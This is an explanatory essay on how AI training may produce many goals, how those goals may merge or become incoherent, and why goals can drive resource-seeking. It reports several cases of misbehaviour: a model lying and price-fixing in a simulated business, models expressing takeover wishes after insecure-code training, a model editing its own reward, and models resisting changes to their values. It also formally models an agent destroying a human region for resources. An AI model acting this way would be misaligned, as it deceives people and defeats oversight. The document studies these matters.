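*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, starts with a thermostat, which shows a little goal-directed behaviour. It keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. Animals do better, though not always. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, go inside to check it, and come back for the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the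 same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The first wasp seemed to follow a fixed routine, while the second behaved as if she wanted the cricket in the burrow.

The second wasp's approach works against more kinds of obstacle, so any process that selects for results, such as evolution or AI training, will tend to favour it. Developers who train an AI on thousands of hard and varied tasks reward any ability to notice obstacles and get around them.

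Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable, a fictional AI in their book, to illustrate why a trained system might want many things. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that Sable's training gives it tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. Each tendency helps with almost any task. Training rewards behaviour regardless of the reason for it, so a system that seeks knowledge only when it is useful can score as well as one that seeks knowledge for its own sake. When Sable later works on mathematics problems, it pursues knowledge partly for reasons unrelated to solving them.

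Sable is invented, and the evidence that useful tendencies turn into final goals comes mainly from humans. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but few are eager to donate to sperm and egg banks. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offered to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children for one dollar, which is genetically like having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take the poll very seriously, since the sample was not representative and some respondents may have distrusted the superbeing.

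*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder has a result in mind and can change what she selects for when the animals turn out wrong. This is a good reason to expect a closer match between what developers want and what they get. But breeders also get traits they didn't intend, such as the breathing trouble of flat-faced dogs. And a dog bred to herd sheep still wants food and company.

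### Shards, and whether reward is the goal

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, describes how reward could build up many wants. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, they think a person's values are influences on her decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles at her, for example, her brain's reward centre activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After many such events she has a friendship shard, which affects what she does when her friends are around.

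Something similar could happen in an AI. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The reward strengthens whatever the agent did beforehand, which might be reading error messages closely one time and asking the user a question another time. Since these habits help in different situations, training can strengthen each without merging them into a single goal. But a shard would count as a final goal only if the agent pursued some outcome for its own sake, as the second wasp seemed to do. This doesn't settle whether a more capable system would later make its shards more coherent.

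Training might instead produce just one goal, reward itself. Such a system would be a narrow optimiser no matter how varied its training was. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that training would rarely produce a reward optimiser, which he defined as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task were to eat pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner's reason was that reward changes a network without the network having to represent or seek it. *Two notions of a goal*, another LessWrong post, makes a related distinction between the measure of success used in training and the states an agent aims for when it acts.

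The dispute is still open. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since limited his essay's claim to one family of methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without learning a separate model of the environment.

In a later review on his website, TurnTrout, Alex Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge a Claude model, step by step, into changing its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models, however, have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts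 about it. He also warns that such experiments are hard to interpret because different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even if training did create a desire for reward, it might not replace the system's other desires.

### Goals that fit the training but not the intention

Training also has trouble selecting a single goal because different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely end up with "a whole plethora of preferences", since many combinations of drives would get the barn painted.

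The difference shows when circumstances change. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, and then pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Suppose that in training the more helpful of two answers is always also the longer one. *TIE training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls verbosity a spurious feature because it goes along with an answer's true value in training without determining it. Suppose also that the system scores each answer as

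U = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × length,

where w is between 0 and 1. Every value of w picks the right answer in training. Later, a user asks for a phone number. A short reply scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for length, while a rambling one scores 6 and 9. At w = 0.9 the system prefers the short reply, by 9.1 to 6.3. At w = 0.5 it prefers the rambling one, by 7.5 to 5.5. The change comes at two thirds.

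The system has a single goal only if w is exactly 0 or 1, and at every value in between it has both goals. Flattery and the appearance of success can also accompany good answers in training, so either could become part of the mixture. Mixed goals therefore look likely, although we cannot infer from the number of possible mixtures how often training produces each one. Developers can add short, helpful answers to the training data, but only after they notice the problem.

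Human ratings can add goals too, because people often choose something as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards from human choices cannot tell these cases apart, so it can reward the vegetables for their own sake.

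They show how badly this can go in a world with three states. An agent starts in an ordinary state that gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach a state that is useful only as a means and gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there. The next move takes it to the end that the human wants, which gives a large reward, and then it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the reward for the end is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

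Now suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the means a value of 5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 under that function, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and the human loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. The mistake is this harmful because the means is easy to stay at and the end is hard to revisit. Marklund and colleagues are studying reward functions, and if Turner is right, a trained system need not want exactly what its reward function scores. Still, their example shows that an extra goal of small value can keep an agent from pursuing a much more valuable one.

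### Wants learned from human text

Before developers reward a language model for anything, they train it to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that most of an AI assistant's character already comes from this stage. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to represent what each of them wants. In this way, it learns to simulate a huge cast of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

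On this account, a rewarded answer strengthens the habit that produced it and is also evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. The best support for this comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model then expresses desires to harm humans or take over the world, although nothing in its new training mentions either. This makes more sense if the model has inferred a malicious character, since someone who slips security holes into other people's programs probably has other bad traits. It is hard to explain if training only reinforces a habit of writing bad code. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change does not appear.

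A model that learns a character could therefore acquire many of that character's wants at once. Developers who reward patience and honesty might get a character who also cares about fairness, even if they never rewarded fairness. Marks and colleagues predict, for example, that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it would also prefer not to be retrained to comply with them. Since people wrote most of the training text, these wants should be closer to human ones than wants that arise as by-products of reward. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* states that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default".

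But some characters in the text are not human and do not have rich goals. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal. The continuation it generated gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this, and think it drew on stories about AI. Writers invented the paperclip maximiser as a warning, and it is now one of the characters a model can imitate.

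### Alien by-products or roughly human values

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that imitation makes an AI human-like inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. This would not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They think predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one person. If so, a model's kindness might be a performance by something with quite different wants. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they concede that human concepts might become part of an AI's drives. But they think this helps little, because the AI would have to care about the right things in exactly the right way, which is hard to achieve.

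Much of this is compatible with the persona account. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant, as one would distinguish an author from a character, and they describe only the Assistant as human-like. They point to features inside models that are active on text about secretive or sycophantic people. When researchers artificially activate these features, the Assistant becomes secretive or sycophantic too. They caution that features carried over from the text may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

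The two sides disagree about whether the network has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In the first, the network is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the second, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals beyond doing so. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and whether this will change as training changes. The actress example shows that a performer can play a role well without resembling it, but it assumes that there is a performer with a life outside the role. The insecure-code results suggest that characters matter a great deal in today's assistants. If developers train models less on text and more by rewarding success at long tasks, drives like Sable's would presumably be more likely to form.

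Both accounts predict complex goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many strange wants left over from training, while Marks and colleagues expect the wants of a human-like character. Such a character could still be dangerous, and Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Whether learned values would protect humans depends on what those values are and what the AI would have to give up to act on them.

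### Expressed values and goals that steer action

An expressed value is a consideration that shows in what a system says, such as honesty or thoroughness. A goal keeps the system working towards an outcome even when something gets in the way. Fabre could tell his two wasps apart only by moving the cricket. Collecting expressed values is much easier than running a test like his, and most of the evidence is about values.

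In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from eight days in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgement than on facts. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values that seemed to influence Claude's responses, and found 3,307 different ones. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, and many came up disproportionately in particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

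Claude's 3,307 value labels do not each represent a separate goal. Some overlap, and an assistant whose only aim was to give each user a good answer would express different values in different conversations, just as a shop assistant talks about comfort to one customer and price to another. The most common values were also among the most stable across tasks, which fits the idea of a single aim. But pleasing the user cannot be Claude's only aim. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. In those conversations it repeated the user's values only 1.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% when it was supportive.

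Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers. They also say they are describing patterns in responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave models no task, which came closer to testing what goals they have. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each and told each agent that it could do what it wanted. Each agent worked in ten cycles and left itself a note at the end of each one. It could store memories and message a human operator, but it could not run code or act on the outside world.

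In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm that used "negative pheromones", and wrote a program to test it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own memory. In the other seven, the agents philosophised about their own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did each of the three once.

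Since every model received the same instructions, the differences between them probably come mostly from training. Their similarities are harder to interpret because the instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which nearly made exploration an assigned task. Szeider also used settings that add little randomness, which would make repeated runs of one model more alike, although Grok's runs differed even with this randomness set to zero.

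No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This suggests that the agents were not strongly committed to their projects, though it may be weak evidence of what the models would do with more tools or more time. The o3 agent had written a program that it could not run. It planned to fix the bugs it had found, but it never asked the operator for a way to run the program, which an agent that badly wanted to know whether its algorithm worked would have had good reason to do.

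A goal can also override a value that a system usually expresses. Anthropic trains Claude to be honest, but Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. The instructions supplied the goal, so the simulation is weak evidence about the model's intrinsic goals. It does show that profit influenced the model's actions more than honesty did, at least in that setting.

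## How reflection and scale may simplify or scatter goals

Training probably gives an AI system many goals, but the system may not keep them all. An AI that reflects on its values could merge them into a few general ones and end up closer to a paperclip maximiser than it started. Alternatively, as systems get larger, their behaviour could become too erratic to pursue any goal consistently, and knowing their goals would then not help us much to predict what they will do.

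### Merging many values into a few

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how the merging could happen. In value systematisation, an agent learns to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. A physicist who simplifies her theories has to keep them consistent with the data, while an agent that simplifies its values has to give up some of what it valued before. Ngo calls the agent's reluctance to do so conservatism.

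His clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Suppose a woman lives by twenty moral rules, such as keeping promises, telling the truth and helping her neighbours. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, so if any pair can conflict, a complete code needs up to 190 rulings on which rule takes priority. She then decides that every rule was really a way of making people's lives go better. This one principle replaces the twenty rules and settles all their conflicts, but it gives some answers she would once have rejected. Although she used to value honesty for its own sake, she now lies whenever a lie does more good than harm.

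Ngo thinks something similar could happen to an AI that learns a mixture of values in training. It might come to see curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources as instances of gaining power over the world. A different AI might merge human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards all agents, which would be much better for humans. Ngo mainly worries about a merger that leaves the AI's decent values with little influence. Such a merger might be hard to notice, because the AI could keep behaving honestly as a means to something else.

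Systematisation leaves an agent with fewer wants that are shorter to describe, but those wants apply to more of the world. An AI that likes extra tools while fixing a program wants very little of the world, whereas an AI that wants power has a use for nearly all of it. Merging values could therefore make a resource conflict more likely even if none of the original values was dangerous.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an AI learns to want resources in general, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If wanting money is also the simpler goal, the broader goal may disappear.

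Ngo suggests two ways an AI could systematise its values. Training itself might merge them, because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Or the AI might reason about conflicts between its values, and later training might build its conclusions into the network. He accepts that the idea is very speculative and gives no example of an AI that has systematised its values.

### Reasons to keep the old values

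One commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them. It might use the summary as a quick guide, but it would keep checking the guide against the three things it valued. In the commenter's example, an agent that cares about two people, Alice and Bob, has to make plans on the scale of world politics. It might work to improve the whole economy, but everyone else's welfare would matter to it only as a means to Alice's and Bob's. An AI that makes titanium cubes would refuse to adopt a desire for happiness for much the same reason.

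Ngo replied that values are often too vague to preserve. A person whose rules conflict may have no procedure for choosing between them, and may not have a settled view of what counts as lying. She can keep her rules, but they won't guide her in many cases.

An agent with vague values has a reason to make them more definite, but this need not make them simpler. Another commenter suggested that the woman could settle each conflict by adding a special case, and pointed out that as chess experts improve, their rules become finer and gain more exceptions. With enough special cases, her moral code would become longer than it was at the start. An agent that already gives each of its wants a fixed weight can settle any conflict without changing its values. The pressure to merge values is therefore strongest on an agent that has vague values and prefers general principles.

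Many humans lack that taste for simplicity. Ngo notes that people mainly feel the urge to systematise their morality, and rarely their preferences about food. Even in morality, he says, utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Most people who reflect on their values seem to keep several. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be, if anything, more conservative than humans, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need to economise more.

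### The compression argument

In 2024, Ngo set out a more extreme argument, which he presented as a version of Yudkowsky's reasoning without endorsing it. It starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. A biologist who understands evolution, for example, can explain a huge number of facts about animals with a few principles. A mind builds its goals from the same concepts as its beliefs, so compressing the beliefs should compress the goals too. If this continued as the mind became more capable, it might end with a goal as simple as filling the universe with one tiny molecular pattern that meant nothing to humans, which would effectively make the AI a paperclip maximiser.

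Ngo raised a problem with his own claim about compression. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory could in principle forget many facts about her animals and rederive them later. In practice she remembers them, because deriving them would take far too long. The theory organizes her knowledge better but doesn't reduce it. So Ngo now claims only that intelligence tends to arrange ideas in a hierarchy with simple ones at the top. A mind arranged this way could adopt a general value and still keep the particular values beneath it.

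The step from beliefs to goals has a different problem, which one critic illustrated with a toy example. An AI has to pick a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe this goal in fewer words, but the same five numbers still satisfy it. Similarly, a superintelligence might have a single concept that covered everything humans value. It could then describe human values very briefly, but if it wanted what the concept covered, it would still want all of those things.

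Ngo answered that some goals stop making sense when a person's concepts change. A person who believes the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. Once she learns that it is round, she can describe her old goal only by imagining a world with different physics and a vast conspiracy to fake photographs from space. She will probably adopt a goal that makes sense in her new view of the world, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. The problem is milder for someone who has a goal about "air" and learns that air is a mixture of gases. She must decide how far the proportions can vary before the mixture stops being air.

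These examples show that learning can change a goal as well as its description, at least when the goal is vague or rests on a mistake. They don't show that learning reduces the number of goals. New concepts make new goals possible. For example, a mathematician may badly want to prove a theorem that most people could not state. Dogs seem to want more things than single-celled organisms do, and humans more than dogs.

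Even if goals tended to become simpler, the process might stop long before it reached a molecular pattern. An AI that saw its goals changing would have reason to resist, and Ngo thinks it might give up some intelligence to protect them. He also doubts that the simplest goals for a superintelligence would concern molecules, because it would still think about the world at many scales. "Maximise power" might be about as simple for it as a molecular pattern, and "maximise human flourishing" not much more complicated. Humans would fare very differently under the power and flourishing goals, since an AI that maximised power would have as much use for their resources as a paperclip maximiser would.

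### Failures that serve no goal

All of this assumes that an AI pursues its goals steadily enough for their content to matter. The "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. He and his co-authors tested the theory on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split each model's errors into a systematic part and a random part:

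error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, which is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The first model might be aiming consistently at the wrong thing, while the second is inconsistent.

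Hägele and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and in most tests each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was random. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

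The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance), so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

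A model's errors can become more incoherent even as its behaviour becomes less erratic. Suppose scaling up a model cuts its squared bias from 9 to 1 and its variance from 9 to 4. Its total error falls from 18 to 5, but its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 50% to 80%.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |
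| Larger model | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Larger model, average of four answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to average several answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it usually can't undo a step and try again.

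Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective closely matched what people intended. A mismatch between the two is one of the main ways an AI could acquire a wrong goal. They acknowledge that where the objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. Their results are therefore better evidence about how models fail at their intended tasks than about how a model would pursue a goal that nobody intended.

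### Preferences that become more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each model about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that it would choose one outcome over the other.

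Larger models had firmer preferences that were more consistent with one another. An inconsistent model might prefer a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences like these for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

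Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and calculated the probability of choosing x over y as

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting it would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

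GPT-4o's choices implied some disturbing preferences, such as trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its utility for larger amounts of something often followed a logarithmic curve, on which each extra unit adds value, but less than the one before. On such a curve, going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

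A model could rank all 500 outcomes without contradiction and still care about hundreds of different things. These results therefore count against the idea that larger models lose stable preferences, but they do not support the idea that a model's goals shrink to one. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences were more alike, probably because the models learned from overlapping text.

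The obvious criticism is that the models' answers had no consequences. A model that says it prefers a kayak will never receive one, and people often say they prefer one thing and then choose another. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but they do not claim that any of the models actively resists such a change.

### Choices with consequences

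In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) addressed this criticism by making 20 models from ten providers do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. In another, each model chose one professional task from each of 720 pairs and started work on it. The more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

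The preferences covered many features of the work. Models preferred shorter versions of tasks more strongly when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most liked questions that invited the sort of thing they wrote when free to write anything. Most models would choose their favourite type of question over their least favourite about 97% of the time.

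Several models also tended to favour whichever option appeared in a particular position, which Wang and colleagues had to correct for statistically. They mention another 2026 study, by Yamin and others, that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. Coherence seems to depend partly on how researchers measure it.

A preference also does not necessarily motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The utility functions they fitted correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were highly coherent. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked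 some of these outcomes high and others low.

Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each. If the preferences motivated the models, entries written for a favoured outcome should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to work harder, the resulting entries beat the ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models could have put in more effort.

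The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome attached. Developers train models directly to avoid helping with harm, which could explain this without any wider concern about what happens in the world. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals. Today's models seem to have coherent dispositions to choose, and these affect some of what they do but do not reliably make them work towards the outcomes they choose.

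### How both findings could be true

Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's attempts at the same task differ, while Mazeika and colleagues measured whether its average choices form a consistent order. A model can score badly on one measure and well on the other. For example, a model might pick A over B in 70% of trials, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 85%. On average it ranks the three outcomes consistently, but it still picks B over A in 30% of trials.

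The length of a task also affects how coherent an agent looks. Choosing between two outcomes takes one step, but repairing software takes many. If an agent takes the step that best serves its goal 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it gets through ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, but through fifty only about 8% of the time. Its behaviour over fifty steps could look incoherent even if its goal were perfectly clear. This fits the experiment with small networks, in which larger ones improved their aim faster than their consistency.

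If today's models lack consistency, developers have strong reason to improve it, because an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes is far more useful. Hägele and colleagues expect such error correction to reduce incoherence. It would also give a model's preferences, including unintended ones, more influence over what it does in long projects. Until then, inconsistent agents won't necessarily use few resources, because an agent that starts fifty projects and abandons them all can use as much electricity as one that finishes them.

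## How a final goal becomes a demand for resources

An AI needs means to achieve any goal, and instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including resources. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. If this claim is true, people can predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its final goal.

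Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI's final goal can lead it to seek resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains his reasoning with the paperclip maximiser, which would protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal because each of these leads to more paperclips, so nobody has to program these aims into it.

Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a goal that isn't about matter can require a lot of it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

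Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that some predictions get easier as an agent becomes more capable, in answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. For example, a weak player can't guess a chess program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win. Among other critics, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone, and Mark Waser argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal.

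### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test these claims. They divide the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region, and the action changes that region's state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions require certain resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, and technologies that turn one resource into another.

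Eventually the agent stops, and only the final state of the universe matters to it. Its utility is the sum of its scores for the regions:

U = u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + … + uₙ(sₙ),

where s₁ is the final state of region 1 and u₁(s₁) is the agent's score for that state. The agent picks whichever sequence of actions gives the highest total. What it does in one region can affect another only through the pool of resources.

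Suppose humans live in one of these regions, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that it gives the region the same score whatever state it ends up in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least the resources it uses and also produces new ones, and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. They prove that if such a plan is available in the human region, and the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the human region.

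The proof is short. If the agent leaves the region alone, it is limited elsewhere to what it can achieve without the region's resources. If it takes those resources, it does better elsewhere and loses nothing in the region, because it doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

The result depends very little on the agent's goals. It requires the agent to be indifferent to the human region and to have some use for more resources. An agent can meet both conditions whether it cares about one feature of one distant region or ten thousand features of ten thousand regions.

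### A small numerical case

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though it may give 1s more weight in some regions than in others.

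A toy world has two regions of six bits each, a workshop and a region where humans live. The workshop starts as 000000, and each 1 there is worth one point to the agent. The human region starts as 101101, which its inhabitants prefer. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the humans alone, it can burn three of the workshop's bits and use the energy to turn the other three into 1s, for a score of 3. If it burns all six human bits instead, it can turn all six workshop bits into 1s, for a score of 6. An agent that is indifferent to the human region therefore destroys it to gain three extra points.

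The table adds four agents that are not indifferent to the human region. Two of them want 1s there as well. The other two want the exact pattern 101101 there and give no points for anything else. The general model allows this kind of preference, but the Bit Universe does not include it.

| What the agent wants in the human region | Human region afterwards | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | XXXXXX | 6 |
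| 1s, worth 0.1 each | XXXXXX | 6 |
| 1s, worth 2 each | 111111 | 14 |
| The pattern 101101, worth 2 | XXXXXX | 6 |
| The pattern 101101, worth 4 | 101101 | 7 |

Only the last agent leaves the humans as they were. The agent that values 1s in the human region at 2 points cares more about that region than about its own workshop, but it overwrites the pattern because it values the 1s rather than the pattern. The agent that values the pattern at 2 points doesn't value it enough to preserve it, since it would score 3 + 2 = 5 by leaving the region alone and 6 by burning it.

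Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. Let Δu be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of the human region. If the region's resources would add more than Δu to the agent's utility elsewhere, the agent takes some of them under every optimal strategy. In the example, the resources add 3 points, so a preference about the region can protect it only if the preference is worth more than 3 points and favours the state that humans need.

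Tipler's argument from abundance fails in this model. Suppose the workshop has 1,000 bits instead of six. The agent can score 500 without touching the humans and 503 by burning their region, so the region is still worth three points to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to the Earth. Living things hold on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land, as much as the land receives in ten days of sunlight at about 10⁷ joules a day. An AI might find far more energy in space, but it would still gain from taking the Earth's unless taking it used up more resources than it yielded.

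The region stays worth three points only because the agent values the 503rd workshop bit as much as the first, so its marginal value of resources never falls. If it gained nothing from workshop bits beyond the 400th, it could reach its maximum with its own materials and would have no reason to burn anyone else's. The model therefore depends on whether the agent's goals are satiable, not on how many it has.

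The inhabitants of the Bit Universe also can't resist the agent or offer it anything in exchange. The general model can include both resistance and trade, and in that model the agent trades with humans whenever trade yields more than force. Waser's argument therefore holds for an agent that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic in other ways, such as always finding the best strategy and existing outside the universe it acts on. They think a less perfect agent would probably take the same resources if it could work out how.

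### Keeping options open

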